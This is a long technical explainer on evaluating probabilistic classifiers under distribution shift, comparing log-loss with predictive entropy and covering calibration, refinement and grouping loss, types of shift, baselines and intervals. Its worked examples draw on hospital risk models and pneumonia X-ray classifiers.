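# Log-loss and predictive entropy for judging classifiers on shifted target distributions

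## The two measures and the kinds of shift

Log-loss and predictive entropy are two measures for judging a probabilistic classifier, which gives each input a probability for every possible label. Log-loss compares those probabilities with the true labels. Predictive entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are, so it needs no labels. This difference matters most when a classifier is used outside the setting its training data came from, because labels from the new setting are often scarce or missing.

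Three Dutch hospitals use a model that estimates the risk that patients about to leave intensive care will be readmitted or die within seven days. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate version on each hospital's records and tested it on patients from the others. They deliberately left out recalibration to see how accurate the raw probabilities would be at a new hospital. The version from OLVG, a large teaching hospital, predicted an average risk of 6.8% for OLVG's own patients, and 6.9% of them had the outcome. For patients at Amsterdam University Medical Center (Amsterdam UMC), it predicted 10.0%, but only 5.9% had the outcome. Most of the error came from cardiac surgery patients, for whom it predicted 8.5% and the observed rate was 2.2%. It also ranked patients less accurately at Amsterdam UMC. Its area under the ROC curve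 (AUC), the chance that a patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it, was 74.0% at OLVG and 70.5% at Amsterdam UMC, where a locally trained version reached 76.5%. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats such losses as expected when a model is moved, since hospitals differ in disease prevalence, referral patterns, scanners, laboratory assays and record systems.

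### Terms and formulas

Each input x has a label y, which is one of K classes. The source distribution s(x, y) produced the labelled training data. The target distribution t(x, y) is the one on which people use and judge the classifier. For the OLVG model, the source is OLVG's patients and the target in the case above is Amsterdam UMC's patients. For an input x, the classifier outputs a probability p(k | x) for each class k, and these probabilities add up to one.

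Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the true class the highest probability. It is not very informative when one class is rare. For example, a rule that predicts "no readmission" for every patient is 94.1% accurate at Amsterdam UMC.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the label frequencies among the inputs that receive them. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome. The expected calibration error, a common summary, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, weighted by bin size. A model can rank inputs well and still be poorly calibrated. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model kept an AUC of nearly 0.90 on patients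 from outside its development data, but those patients had only 61% as many events as it predicted.

Log-loss is the average of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. For n labelled inputs it is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

and its unit is the bit. It also goes by the names negative log-likelihood and cross-entropy loss. Much software uses the natural logarithm, so its results are in nats, and one divides by 0.693 to get bits. A perfect score is 0. There is no upper limit, since a single true label with probability zero makes the whole average infinite.

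Predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of the label distribution that the classifier predicts for one input:

H(x) = −Σₖ p(k | x) log₂ p(k | x)

Evaluators usually average predictive entropy over inputs. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log₂ K when all K classes have equal probability. Low predictive entropy means the classifier is certain, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a classifier gives one class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Its loss is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits if the favoured class is right, and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits if it is wrong. The entropy of the prediction is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits, whatever the true label is. If the favoured class is right in 90% of such cases, the average loss is also 0.469 bits. If it is right in only 60%, the average loss is 1.42 bits, but the entropy is still 0.469 bits.

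Log-loss L depends on the true label y, but predictive entropy H does not, so anyone who has the model and some target inputs can compute entropy. Using more inputs gives a more precise estimate of the model's average certainty but no information about its correctness. The loss-entropy gap is average log-loss minus average predictive entropy on the same target. In the example, it is zero when 90% of the predictions are right and 0.95 bits when 60% are. A positive gap means the model is overconfident on average, but the gap can also be negative. Suppose a model gave every patient at Amsterdam UMC a risk of 10%, the average that the OLVG version produced there. Its entropy would be 0.469 bits and its log-loss only 0.339 bits, because 94.1% of the patients did not have the predicted event. The model would be underconfident even though it overstates the risk, because it puts too little probability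 on the common outcome.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a large comparison of methods on shifted data, also distinguishes log-loss, which is a proper scoring rule, from entropy and expected calibration error, which are not. The expected value of a proper scoring rule is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Entropy and expected calibration error have trivial optima. A classifier that always puts all its probability on the same class has zero entropy, and one that returns the overall class frequencies for every input has no calibration error. However, very small probabilities can weigh too heavily in the average log-loss. Log-loss also combines miscalibration with refinement loss, the part that remains after perfect recalibration.

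### How source and target can differ

A joint distribution factors in two ways, as s(x) s(y | x) and as s(y) s(x | y). Covariate shift changes s(x) and keeps s(y | x) fixed, while label shift changes s(y) and keeps s(x | y) fixed.

Under covariate shift, the inputs have a different distribution on the target, t(x) ≠ s(x), while the label probabilities given the input stay the same, t(y | x) = s(y | x). Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a model trained on prostate MRI scans of mostly younger men and then used in a clinic with a different age mix, where prostates differ in size and appearance. Every training label is still correct for its own image, but few of the labeled images are of the kind the clinic mostly sees. Castro and colleagues note that a predictor of the true s(y | x) would be equally valid on the target, but a model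 too simple to capture that relation can predict poorly there. A common remedy is to weight each source example by its importance weight, t(x)/s(x).

Weighting does not help where the source has no examples. Maasstad Ziekenhuis, the third Dutch hospital, performs no cardiac surgery, so no one can estimate from its records how often cardiac surgery patients would return there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states that the usual measure of change in label probabilities is ill-defined where source and target inputs do not overlap, so it could not be estimated from any data.

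Under label shift, the class frequencies differ, t(y) ≠ s(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, t(x | y) = s(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January, it flags 5% of patients. The lungs of pneumonia patients look the same as in August, but a suspicious X-ray is now more likely to come from a patient with pneumonia. By Bayes' rule, t(y | x) is proportional to s(y | x) × t(y)/s(y).

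The effect can be large. If the true January rate is 5%, an X-ray that indicated a 10% chance of pneumonia in August indicates an 85% chance in January, because the odds of 1 to 9 grow by a factor of about 53. A classifier that was perfectly calibrated in August still assigns a probability of 0.9 to "no pneumonia". Its entropy on such X-rays remains 0.469 bits, but its expected loss rises from 0.469 to 2.86 bits. The training labels are still correct, and so is what they show about the appearance of each class, but the class proportions are out of date.

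Concept shift means that the label probabilities given the input differ between source and target, t(y | x) ≠ s(y | x). Label shift usually changes these probabilities too, as the X-ray example shows, but by a known rule that needs only the class frequencies. People keep the term concept shift for changes without such a rule, and some definitions, like the one in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), also require the input distribution to stay the same. Castro and colleagues give the example of international projects whose centres follow different annotation policies or grading scales, so that the same image would get different labels in different centres and the training labels would be wrong for the target. They see no clear solution other than adjusting the labels or annotating some of the data again.

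A class may also be absent from training. After 2020, certain hazy patches on chest X-rays that had counted as bacterial pneumonia could be signs of COVID-19 pneumonia. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists this under concept shift, which is fair, but for a classifier with no COVID-19 class it is worse than a change of frequencies, because no training label expresses the right answer. Log-loss is then undefined for these inputs, because the classifier assigns no probability to the true label. (If the class is on the classifier's list but had no training examples, log-loss is defined and usually very large.) For this reason, Ovadia and colleagues used entropy and confidence instead when they tested classifiers on images from outside the K classes. Most of their methods gave confident answers when a model trained on handwritten digits received images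 from a different dataset, Not-MNIST. Lipton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every class in the target also occurs in the source.

Real target distributions seldom show only one kind of shift. In the Dutch data, cardiac surgery patients made up about 60% of the test patients at OLVG and 47% at Amsterdam UMC. If the outcome had been as common within each group at Amsterdam UMC as at OLVG, the different mix would have made the rate at Amsterdam UMC about 7.7%, above OLVG's 6.9%. The actual rate was 5.9%, because the outcome was about half as common among cardiac surgery patients there (2.2% against 4.3%) and somewhat less common among the others (9.2% against 10.8%). So the share of cardiac surgery patients cannot explain the overestimate. These averages cannot show whether it came from finer differences between the patients, which would still be covariate shift, or from a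 difference in how readily the hospitals readmit people, which would be concept shift if the inputs do not record it.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports pneumonia in 34.2% of chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). This difference is consistent with label shift, but something else must have changed too, because the AUC of the Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images. Pure label shift would leave AUC unchanged, since AUC depends only on the scores within each class. One possible cause is the labels, which came from different text-processing systems at the two sites.

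Covariate shift and label shift remain the most popular assumptions in the research literature, partly because they are easy to compute with. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that neither is sufficient alone for common tasks, and studies a kind of shift that amounts to one followed by the other. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a label shift also satisfies the covariate shift assumption when the input fully determines the label.

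### Bits gained over the baseline

Log-loss needs a reference point because 0.8 bits, for example, would be poor for two classes but excellent for a thousand. The uniform baseline gives all K classes equal probability. Its log-loss is log₂ K bits on any target whose labels are among the K classes, which is 1 bit for two classes, 3.32 for ten and 9.97 for a thousand. Bits gained over the baseline are the baseline's log-loss minus the classifier's.

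A binary classifier can have a higher log-loss than the uniform baseline, which gives each class a probability of 0.5. If it always gives 0.9 to the class it predicts, it has to be right about 73% of the time to match that baseline. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) drew deliberately biased source samples from four public datasets, 50 times each, and measured target log-loss in bits. On three of the four, both ordinary and importance-weighted logistic regression had significantly higher average log-loss than the uniform baseline.

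When classes are unbalanced, the uniform baseline is easy to beat. A constant forecast of 5.9% for every patient at Amsterdam UMC has a log-loss of 0.32 bits, a gain of 0.68 bits over that baseline, yet it uses no information about individual patients. Ovadia and colleagues call such a forecast calibrated but uninformative, which makes sense only if the baseline is the class frequencies. Anyone who reports bits gained should therefore state the baseline.

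Some authors use the word "informative" differently, to mean having low predictive entropy. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017), for example, describes predictions as "more informative (smaller target prediction entropy)". The paper belongs to a line of research on classifiers whose entropy bounds their log-loss. The usage isn't misleading in the paper's illustration, because richer features reduced both measures on the target. Average entropy fell from 0.93 to 0.73 bits and log-loss fell from 0.74 to 0.53, so bits gained over the uniform baseline rose from 0.26 to 0.47.

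For classifiers in general, entropy and log-loss can move in opposite directions. Suppose a binary classifier gives 0.6 to its favoured class and is right 60% of the time. Its entropy and log-loss are both 0.971 bits, a gain of 0.029. If every 0.6 is replaced by 0.9 without any new information, entropy drops to 0.469 bits, but log-loss rises to 1.42 bits and the gain falls to −0.42. This change would count as an improvement if low entropy were treated as informative. From here on, "informative" refers to bits gained and "certain" refers to low entropy.

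### What the evaluator has to work with

What an evaluator can compute depends on the available data. With some labels from the target, the evaluator can estimate log-loss, accuracy, calibration and bits gained directly. The main worry is then whether the labelled sample is large enough and representative of the target. Amsterdam UMC could have such labels within days, since the outcome is known a week after each patient leaves intensive care.

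More often the evaluator has source labels and unlabelled target inputs, for example OLVG's complete records and the measurements of Amsterdam UMC's patients, whose outcomes are not yet available. Lipton and colleagues work in this situation and state that the task is impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes. If the evaluator assumes covariate shift or label shift, source labels can replace the missing target labels after reweighting. The lack of target labels also affects model building. Liu and Ziebart could not use cross-validation on the target to choose the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small.

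An evaluator may also have only unlabelled target inputs. A hospital would be in this position if a vendor gave it a finished model without the patient records used to train it. The hospital could compute predictive entropy for every patient on the ward, but it could not compute log-loss and would have no source data for estimating it.

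## How log-loss and entropy relate to calibration and accuracy

A hospital that can compute only predictive entropy can use it to estimate log-loss if the classifier is calibrated on the hospital's own patients, because average entropy then equals average log-loss. Without calibration, either can be larger. Splitting log-loss into parts shows why, and which part, the calibration loss, recalibration can remove. All averages are over the target distribution. A classifier can have no calibration loss on the source distribution and a large one on the target.

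### Why the true probabilities have the lowest log-loss

Take a single target input. Let tₖ be the true probability of class k for this input and pₖ the probability that the classifier predicts. The expected loss is

−Σₖ tₖ log₂ pₖ = H(t) + KL(t ‖ p)

Here H(t) = −Σₖ tₖ log₂ tₖ is the entropy of the true label distribution, and KL(t ‖ p) = Σₖ tₖ log₂(tₖ/pₖ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra bits of log-loss from predicting p instead of the true probabilities t. The equation holds because the Σₖ tₖ log₂ tₖ terms cancel when we add the two expressions.

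The divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Putting z = pₖ/tₖ and summing over the classes that can occur gives

Σₖ tₖ ln(pₖ/tₖ) ≤ Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) ≤ 0

The left side is the divergence in nats with its sign reversed, so the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only if p equals t for every class. The expected log-loss is therefore lowest only at the true probabilities, which makes log-loss a strictly proper score. Accuracy is not strictly proper. If the true probability of a class is 0.6, predictions of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.99 for it all have the same expected accuracy, but only 0.6 has the lowest expected log-loss. A prediction of 0.9 has an expected log-loss of 1.42 bits, of which 0.971 are entropy and 0.449 are divergence.

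Averaging over target inputs gives L = H(Y | X) + E[KL(t ‖ p)], where H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the true label distributions. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call H(Y | X) the irreducible loss and the average divergence the epistemic loss. No classifier that uses the same inputs can do better than the irreducible loss, but a hospital that records more about each patient may lower it.

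We usually don't know t, so we can't tell whether a log-loss of 0.7 bits comes from a nearly perfect classifier on a noisy problem or a poor classifier on an easy one. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) makes the same point about the Brier score, another strictly proper score, which averages the squared differences between predicted probabilities and labels.

### Calibration loss and refinement loss

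Evaluators can get further by comparing predictions with label frequencies instead of with t. Consider all target inputs that receive the same predicted distribution p, and let cₖ be the share of them that belong to class k. Their average loss is −Σₖ cₖ log₂ pₖ, which equals H(c) + KL(c ‖ p) by the same algebra as before. Averaging over all predictions gives

L = E[KL(c ‖ p)] + E[H(c)]

The average divergence is the calibration loss, and the average entropy of c is the refinement loss. Kull and Flach trace this decomposition to Murphy's work on the Brier score in the 1970s, which DeGroot and Fienberg extended to proper scores in general.

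Recalibration replaces each predicted distribution p with another distribution g(p). The inputs that received p then have an average loss of H(c) + KL(c ‖ g(p)), which is lowest when g(p) = c. So perfect recalibration removes all of the calibration loss and none of the refinement loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines calibration loss equivalently as the classifier's loss minus the lowest loss that any recalibration of its outputs can reach.

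Kull and Flach illustrate the split of log-loss into calibration loss and refinement loss with eight test cases, five of them in class 1. They report log-loss in nats, but the figures here are in bits. Model 1 gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 in four cases, three of them in class 1, and 0.3 in the other four, two of them in class 1. Model 2 is the same except that it gives 0.4 instead of 0.3. The log-loss is 1.035 bits for Model 1 and 0.987 for Model 2. Both models divide the cases into the same two groups, so both have a refinement loss of 0.906 bits, the average of H(0.75) and H(0.5). The calibration loss is 0.129 bits for Model 1 and 0.081 for Model 2. Model 2 is better only because its probabilities are closer to the observed frequencies, and after perfect recalibration the models would be identical.

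Part of the calibration loss, which Kull and Flach call the adjustment loss, comes from average predictions that differ from the class frequencies. Model 1 predicts class 1 with an average probability of 0.6, but 62.5% of cases belong to that class. Adding 0.025 to every prediction corrects the average but raises log-loss to 1.056 bits. Multiplying the class probabilities by suitable weights and rescaling them to sum to one also corrects the average, and Kull and Flach prove that this method never increases log-loss when the true class frequencies are known. For Model 1, it reduces log-loss by only 0.003 bits. Correcting the average therefore removes little of Model 1's calibration loss, and a classifier whose average prediction matches the event rate can still be poorly calibrated.

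A lower calibration loss does not guarantee a better classifier, because refinement loss can change at the same time. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two perfectly calibrated binary classifiers that each predict either 0.25 or 0.75 for class 1. The four combinations of predictions are equally common. The label is never class 1 when both predict 0.25, always class 1 when both predict 0.75, and class 1 half the time when they disagree. Each classifier has a log-loss of 0.811 bits, all of it refinement loss. Averaging their predictions introduces a calibration loss of 0.208 bits but lowers the refinement loss to 0.5 bits, because the average separates the cases in which the classifiers agree from those in which they disagree. The total log-loss therefore falls to 0.708 bits.

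Calibration loss and refinement loss can also improve at different times during training. Berta and colleagues trained a neural network, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and tracked both losses on validation data. The two reached their lowest values at different points, so the version of the network with the lowest total loss minimized neither. If the classifier can be recalibrated on the target distribution, a version with a higher log-loss but a lower refinement loss may be the better choice.

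If every case in a finite test sample has a different predicted distribution, each group contains one case, c is its label, and the refinement loss is zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the calibration term then equals the whole score. Evaluators avoid this by grouping similar predictions or by assuming a smooth or monotone relation between predictions and frequencies, but the estimated relation can be wrong. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted such a recalibration on held-out German credit data and tested it on new cases. Log-loss fell by about a quarter for logistic regression but rose by about a fifth for a random forest, although perfect recalibration could not have raised it for either.

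### Grouping loss

Inputs with the same predicted distribution can have very different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. The classifier is calibrated for this group, but everyone in one subgroup could have cancer, compared with only 20% of the others. The two subgroups would then be of equal size, and giving everyone the same risk would add 0.610 bits per person to the expected log-loss, compared with predicting each subgroup's true rate, because H(0.6) is 0.971 bits and the average entropy within the subgroups is 0.361 bits.

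This is the grouping loss. It is the average divergence between the true probabilities t and the frequencies c, and it splits the refinement loss further:

L = E[KL(c ‖ p)] + E[KL(t ‖ c)] + H(Y | X)

Expected log-loss is the sum of the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. For Model 1 in the example of Kull and Flach, these are 0.129, 0.156 and 0.75 bits. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that under log-loss the grouping loss equals I(Y; X | P), the information about the label that remains in the input once the prediction P is known. Recalibration uses only the prediction, so it cannot recover this information. In their simulations, recalibration reduced the calibration loss almost to zero and left the grouping loss essentially unchanged, while adding a second input variable to the model reduced the grouping loss.

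Grouping loss can be modest in real problems. A forecast of 5.9% for every patient at Amsterdam UMC is calibrated, but the outcome was much rarer among cardiac surgery patients than among the others. Separate forecasts for the two groups would lower the log-loss of 0.32 bits per patient by about 0.017 bits. The full grouping loss is at least that large, since true risks also differ within each group.

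Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to estimate grouping loss using labels, without knowing the true probabilities. They sorted inputs into bins by the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, used a decision tree to split each bin into regions, and compared the share of correct predictions across the regions in each bin. If that share varies more than chance and bin width can explain, the classifier has grouping loss. The estimate is a lower bound because true probabilities can still vary within a region.

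They applied it to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a large set of photographs. On ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the same classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, most networks had substantial grouping loss, which remained after recalibration. One network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of images and underconfident on others. They found similar effects on corrupted photographs, but little or no grouping loss on ordinary ones. A language model they tuned on five question topics also showed grouping loss on five new topics but not on the original five. The method can miss grouping loss, but the contrast suggests that shifted targets make the problem worse. Evaluators should therefore check important subgroups even after confirming calibration on the target as a whole.

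### Bits gained over the class frequencies

When the baseline is a constant forecast of the target's true class frequencies, the split has a simple form. The baseline's log-loss is H(Y), the entropy of those frequencies. The refinement loss is H(Y | P), the uncertainty about the label that remains when one knows the prediction. The difference H(Y) − H(Y | P) is, by definition, the mutual information I(Y; P) between label and prediction. Since L is the calibration loss plus H(Y | P),

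bits gained = H(Y) − L = I(Y; P) − calibration loss

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses the same arrangement for scores in general, comparing the mean scores of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and a constant reference forecast. Mutual information is never negative, so a classifier that scores worse than a constant forecast of the class frequencies must be miscalibrated. Both models in Kull and Flach's example do so, Model 1 by 0.081 bits and Model 2 by 0.033, because their calibration loss exceeds the 0.049 bits of information that the models' predictions carry about the label.

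Calibration alone does not produce a gain. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado consider two equally common kinds of input, one with a 90% chance of class 1 and the other a 10% chance. A classifier that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gains nothing. Predicting 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second would be equally well calibrated and would gain 0.531 bits.

The equation requires the class frequencies of the target. Source frequencies can be a poor baseline for the target, which inflates a classifier's apparent gain. In the pneumonia example, a constant forecast of August's 0.1% rate has a log-loss of 0.500 bits in January, while a constant forecast of January's 5% rate has 0.286. Any classifier's gain in January would therefore appear 0.213 bits larger against the August baseline than against the January one. The uniform baseline avoids this problem, but gains over it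 include log₂ K − H(Y), the advantage of knowing how common each class is.

### When the loss-entropy gap is zero

If the classifier is calibrated on the target, then c equals p for every predicted distribution. Inputs that receive p have an average loss of −Σₖ cₖ log₂ pₖ = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is exactly the entropy of p. Averaging over all predictions, L equals the average predictive entropy and the loss-entropy gap is zero. (Research on text generators calls a similar equality entropy calibration.)

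The proof requires the classifier to be calibrated on the target distribution. The pneumonia classifier was calibrated in August, but in January the gap between its log-loss and its entropy rose from zero to 2.39 bits on the X-rays to which it gave a 10% chance of disease.

The proof also uses the probabilities of all classes. Many evaluations check only whether the predicted class is right as often as its probability implies, which *Beyond calibration* calls top-label calibration. This guarantees a zero gap for two classes, but not for more. Suppose a classifier always gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while their true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The predicted class is right 60% of the time, so the classifier is top-label calibrated. But its entropy is 1.295 bits and its log-loss is 1.612 bits, because it has the two less likely classes in the wrong order. Calibrating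 each class separately would make the gap zero, since each class's contribution to log-loss depends only on the probability given to that class.

For two classes, let p be the predicted probability of class 1 and c the frequency of class 1 among the inputs that receive it. The gap for these inputs is

(c − p) × log₂((1 − p)/p)

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version of this formula for proper scores. The logarithm gives more weight to errors in extreme predictions. Each percentage point of excess confidence adds 0.066 bits to the gap at a prediction of 0.99, but only 0.006 bits at 0.6. At 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the frequency of class 1 does not affect the gap.

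A zero gap between log-loss and predictive entropy does not prove calibration. A binary classifier that always predicts 0.5 has an entropy and a log-loss of 1 bit each on any target, even one where every input belongs to class 1.

A zero gap can also result from errors that cancel out. Suppose a classifier assigns half of the inputs to class 1 and the other half to class 2, always with a probability of 0.9. The class 1 predictions are right 80% of the time and the class 2 predictions are always right. The average loss is 0.786 bits for class 1 predictions and 0.152 bits for class 2 predictions, so the overall loss is 0.469 bits, which equals the entropy. The classifier is also right 90% of the time overall, so comparing its average confidence with its accuracy reveals no miscalibration. Yet it has a calibration loss of 0.108 bits, which recalibrating each predicted class separately could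 remove.

In general, the gap equals the calibration loss plus the refinement loss minus the average predictive entropy. Model 1 in the example of Kull and Flach has a gap of 0.360 bits, nearly three times its calibration loss. Recalibration would move its probabilities closer to 0.5 and raise its entropy, so its current entropy is lower than even the loss that would remain after recalibration. The averaged classifier of Charpentier and Fernandes Machado has a gap of −0.198 bits, although its calibration loss is positive. The gap therefore does not measure how much recalibration would help.

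Gollakota and colleagues studied when a separate model can predict a classifier's loss on individual inputs better than the classifier's own entropy can. They proved that finding such a model is essentially equivalent to finding a violation of multicalibration, which is calibration within many subgroups of inputs. In their experiments, trained loss predictors had a larger advantage over entropy when the classifier's multicalibration was worse. Evaluators can therefore test a classifier by training a model to predict its loss and checking whether the model beats entropy. This test needs labelled data from the distribution of interest, so a hospital that has no outcomes yet cannot use it. For some classifiers, entropy bounds log-loss under certain conditions, even without calibration.

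### Entropy and sharpness

Forecasters call the concentration of predictions sharpness. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines it as a property of the forecasts only, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Low average predictive entropy is one measure of a classifier's sharpness. If two classifiers are both calibrated on the target, the one with lower entropy also has lower log-loss, so the advice amounts to minimising log-loss. If calibration is in doubt, a sharper classifier may just be more overconfident.

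Gneiting and colleagues work mainly with continuous outcomes, but one of their simulations shows why calibration is not enough to judge a forecaster. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a mean from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and a variance of 1. An ideal forecaster knew the mean. A second forecaster ignored it and always predicted the overall distribution of outcomes, which has a variance of 2. A common calibration check, which records where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution, gave essentially perfect results for both, and also for two other forecasters whose individual forecasts were biased. The ideal forecasts are sharper than the constant ones, and their expected log-loss, computed with probability densities in place of probabilities, is half a bit lower.

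The word "sharpness" has other meanings in work on classifiers. Berta and colleagues use it for how much recalibrated predictions improve on the class frequencies, which under log-loss is the mutual information I(Y; P). *Classifier Calibration* (2021) treats it as an older name for refinement loss. Both quantities depend on the labels, unlike sharpness as Gneiting and colleagues define it. A claim that one classifier is sharper on an unlabelled target can therefore only use Gneiting and colleagues' definition.

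### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

Consider three binary classifiers on a target with balanced classes. Each predicts the two classes equally often and is right 80% of the time, whichever class it predicts. They differ only in the probability they give to the predicted class.

| Probability of predicted class | Entropy (bits) | Log-loss (bits) | Loss-entropy gap | Calibration loss | Bits gained |
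|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 | 0 | 0.278 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 1.340 | 1.26 | 0.618 | −0.340 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.854 | −0.12 | 0.132 | 0.146 |

The classes are balanced, so the bits gained are the same whether the baseline is uniform or uses the class frequencies. All three classifiers have a refinement loss of 0.722 bits, and their predictions carry 0.278 bits of information about the label. Perfect recalibration would make the classifiers identical, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, would be enough.

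The classifier that predicts 0.99 has by far the lowest entropy and the highest log-loss. It is right four times out of five but does worse than the uniform baseline, because the loss is 6.64 bits for each wrong prediction and only 0.014 bits for each correct one. The classifier that predicts 0.6 has the highest entropy but still beats the baseline by 0.146 bits. An evaluator without labels who chose the classifier with the lowest entropy would therefore pick the worst one. Accuracy would not help to choose between the classifiers, since it is the same for all of them.

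### Log-loss and the error rate

A classifier's average log-loss in bits is at least as large as its error rate. When the classifier is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true class, so the true class has a probability of at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 1 bit. The loss on a correct prediction is at least 0 bits. A log-loss of 0.05 bits therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least 95%, for any number of classes and without any assumption about calibration.

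The bound is rarely tight. All three classifiers have an error rate of 20%, but the bound allows up to 72.2% for the classifier that predicts 0.8 and 85.4% for the one that predicts 0.6. For the classifier that predicts 0.99, the log-loss is above 1 bit, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. If a binary classifier is calibrated, its error rate is at most half its log-loss, because the entropy of a prediction with confidence m is at least 2(1 − m) bits. For the calibrated classifier in the table, this limit is 36.1%, still well above 20%.

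The bound also cannot rank classifiers by accuracy. A binary classifier that always gives the true class 0.51 makes no errors but has a log-loss of 0.971 bits. It would rank below the classifier that predicts 0.8, which has a log-loss of 0.722 bits and is wrong a fifth of the time. High accuracy does not limit log-loss either. A classifier that is almost certain and right 99% of the time can have an arbitrarily high log-loss if it gives the true class a small enough probability in the remaining 1% of cases.

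Entropy gives no such guarantee without calibration. For the classifier that predicts 0.99, it is 0.081 bits, well below the error rate of 20%.

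## Measuring log-loss with labels from the target

An evaluator who has labels from the target distribution can measure log-loss there without assuming anything about how source and target differ. The evaluator draws a random sample of target cases, labels them, and chooses a baseline. They then compute log-loss, predictive entropy, the gap between them, and accuracy, add uncertainty intervals, and repeat the calculation within groups.

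### The sample and the baseline

The sample has to be random because the cases that are easiest to label are often unusual. If a hospital knows the outcomes only of patients who came back for a check-up, it measures log-loss for those patients and not for the whole ward. An evaluator may label more cases from a small group, but then has to weight each case by one over its chance of selection. The sample should also exclude any cases used to tune or recalibrate the classifier.

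The evaluator should choose the baseline before seeing any results, since it can decide whether a classifier looks good or bad. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sampled cases belong to class A and 100 to class B. The uniform baseline costs 1 bit per case. Predicting the class frequencies, 90% and 10%, for every case costs

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

A classifier with a log-loss of 0.6 bits beats the uniform baseline by 0.4 bits but is 0.131 bits worse than predicting the class frequencies for every input.

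Gains over both baselines are worth reporting. If the evaluator takes the class frequencies from the labelled sample itself, the log-loss of the baseline that uses them will be too low by about (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits for K classes and n labels. This error is 0.0007 bits for two classes and 1,000 labels, but roughly 0.14 bits for 1,000 classes and 5,000 labels.

A baseline also matters when comparing log-loss between targets. If class B makes up half of one target and a tenth of another, the log-loss from predicting the class frequencies falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. A classifier's log-loss will often fall too, even though its predictions are no better. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), which tests text classifiers on changed class mixtures, therefore does not count a lower log-loss on a new mixture as evidence of better calibration.

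### Log-loss, entropy, gap and accuracy

Suppose the classifier in the example always gives a probability of 0.99 to the class it predicts. It is right in 912 of the 1,000 cases. It misses 60 of the 100 class B cases and assigns 28 class A cases to class B.

| Prediction | Log-loss (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Loss-entropy gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.598 | 0.081 | 0.517 | 91.2% |
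| Class frequencies | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 90% |
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The classifier is slightly more accurate than the constant forecast, but its log-loss is clearly higher. The large positive gap between its log-loss and its average entropy suggests that overconfidence is the reason. Perfect recalibration would lower the log-loss to 0.388 bits, so the classifier does extract some useful information from the inputs. The estimate of the gap is usually more precise when both averages use the same cases, although an evaluator could average entropy over the whole target.

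### Intervals

The standard error of the log-loss is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √n. For the classifier above it is 0.059 bits, which gives a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.71 bits. A bootstrap interval works better when the losses are skewed. To compute it, the evaluator draws 1,000 losses from the sample with replacement, averages them, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the averages. If some patients contribute several cases, the evaluator should resample patients, because resampling individual cases would make the interval too narrow.

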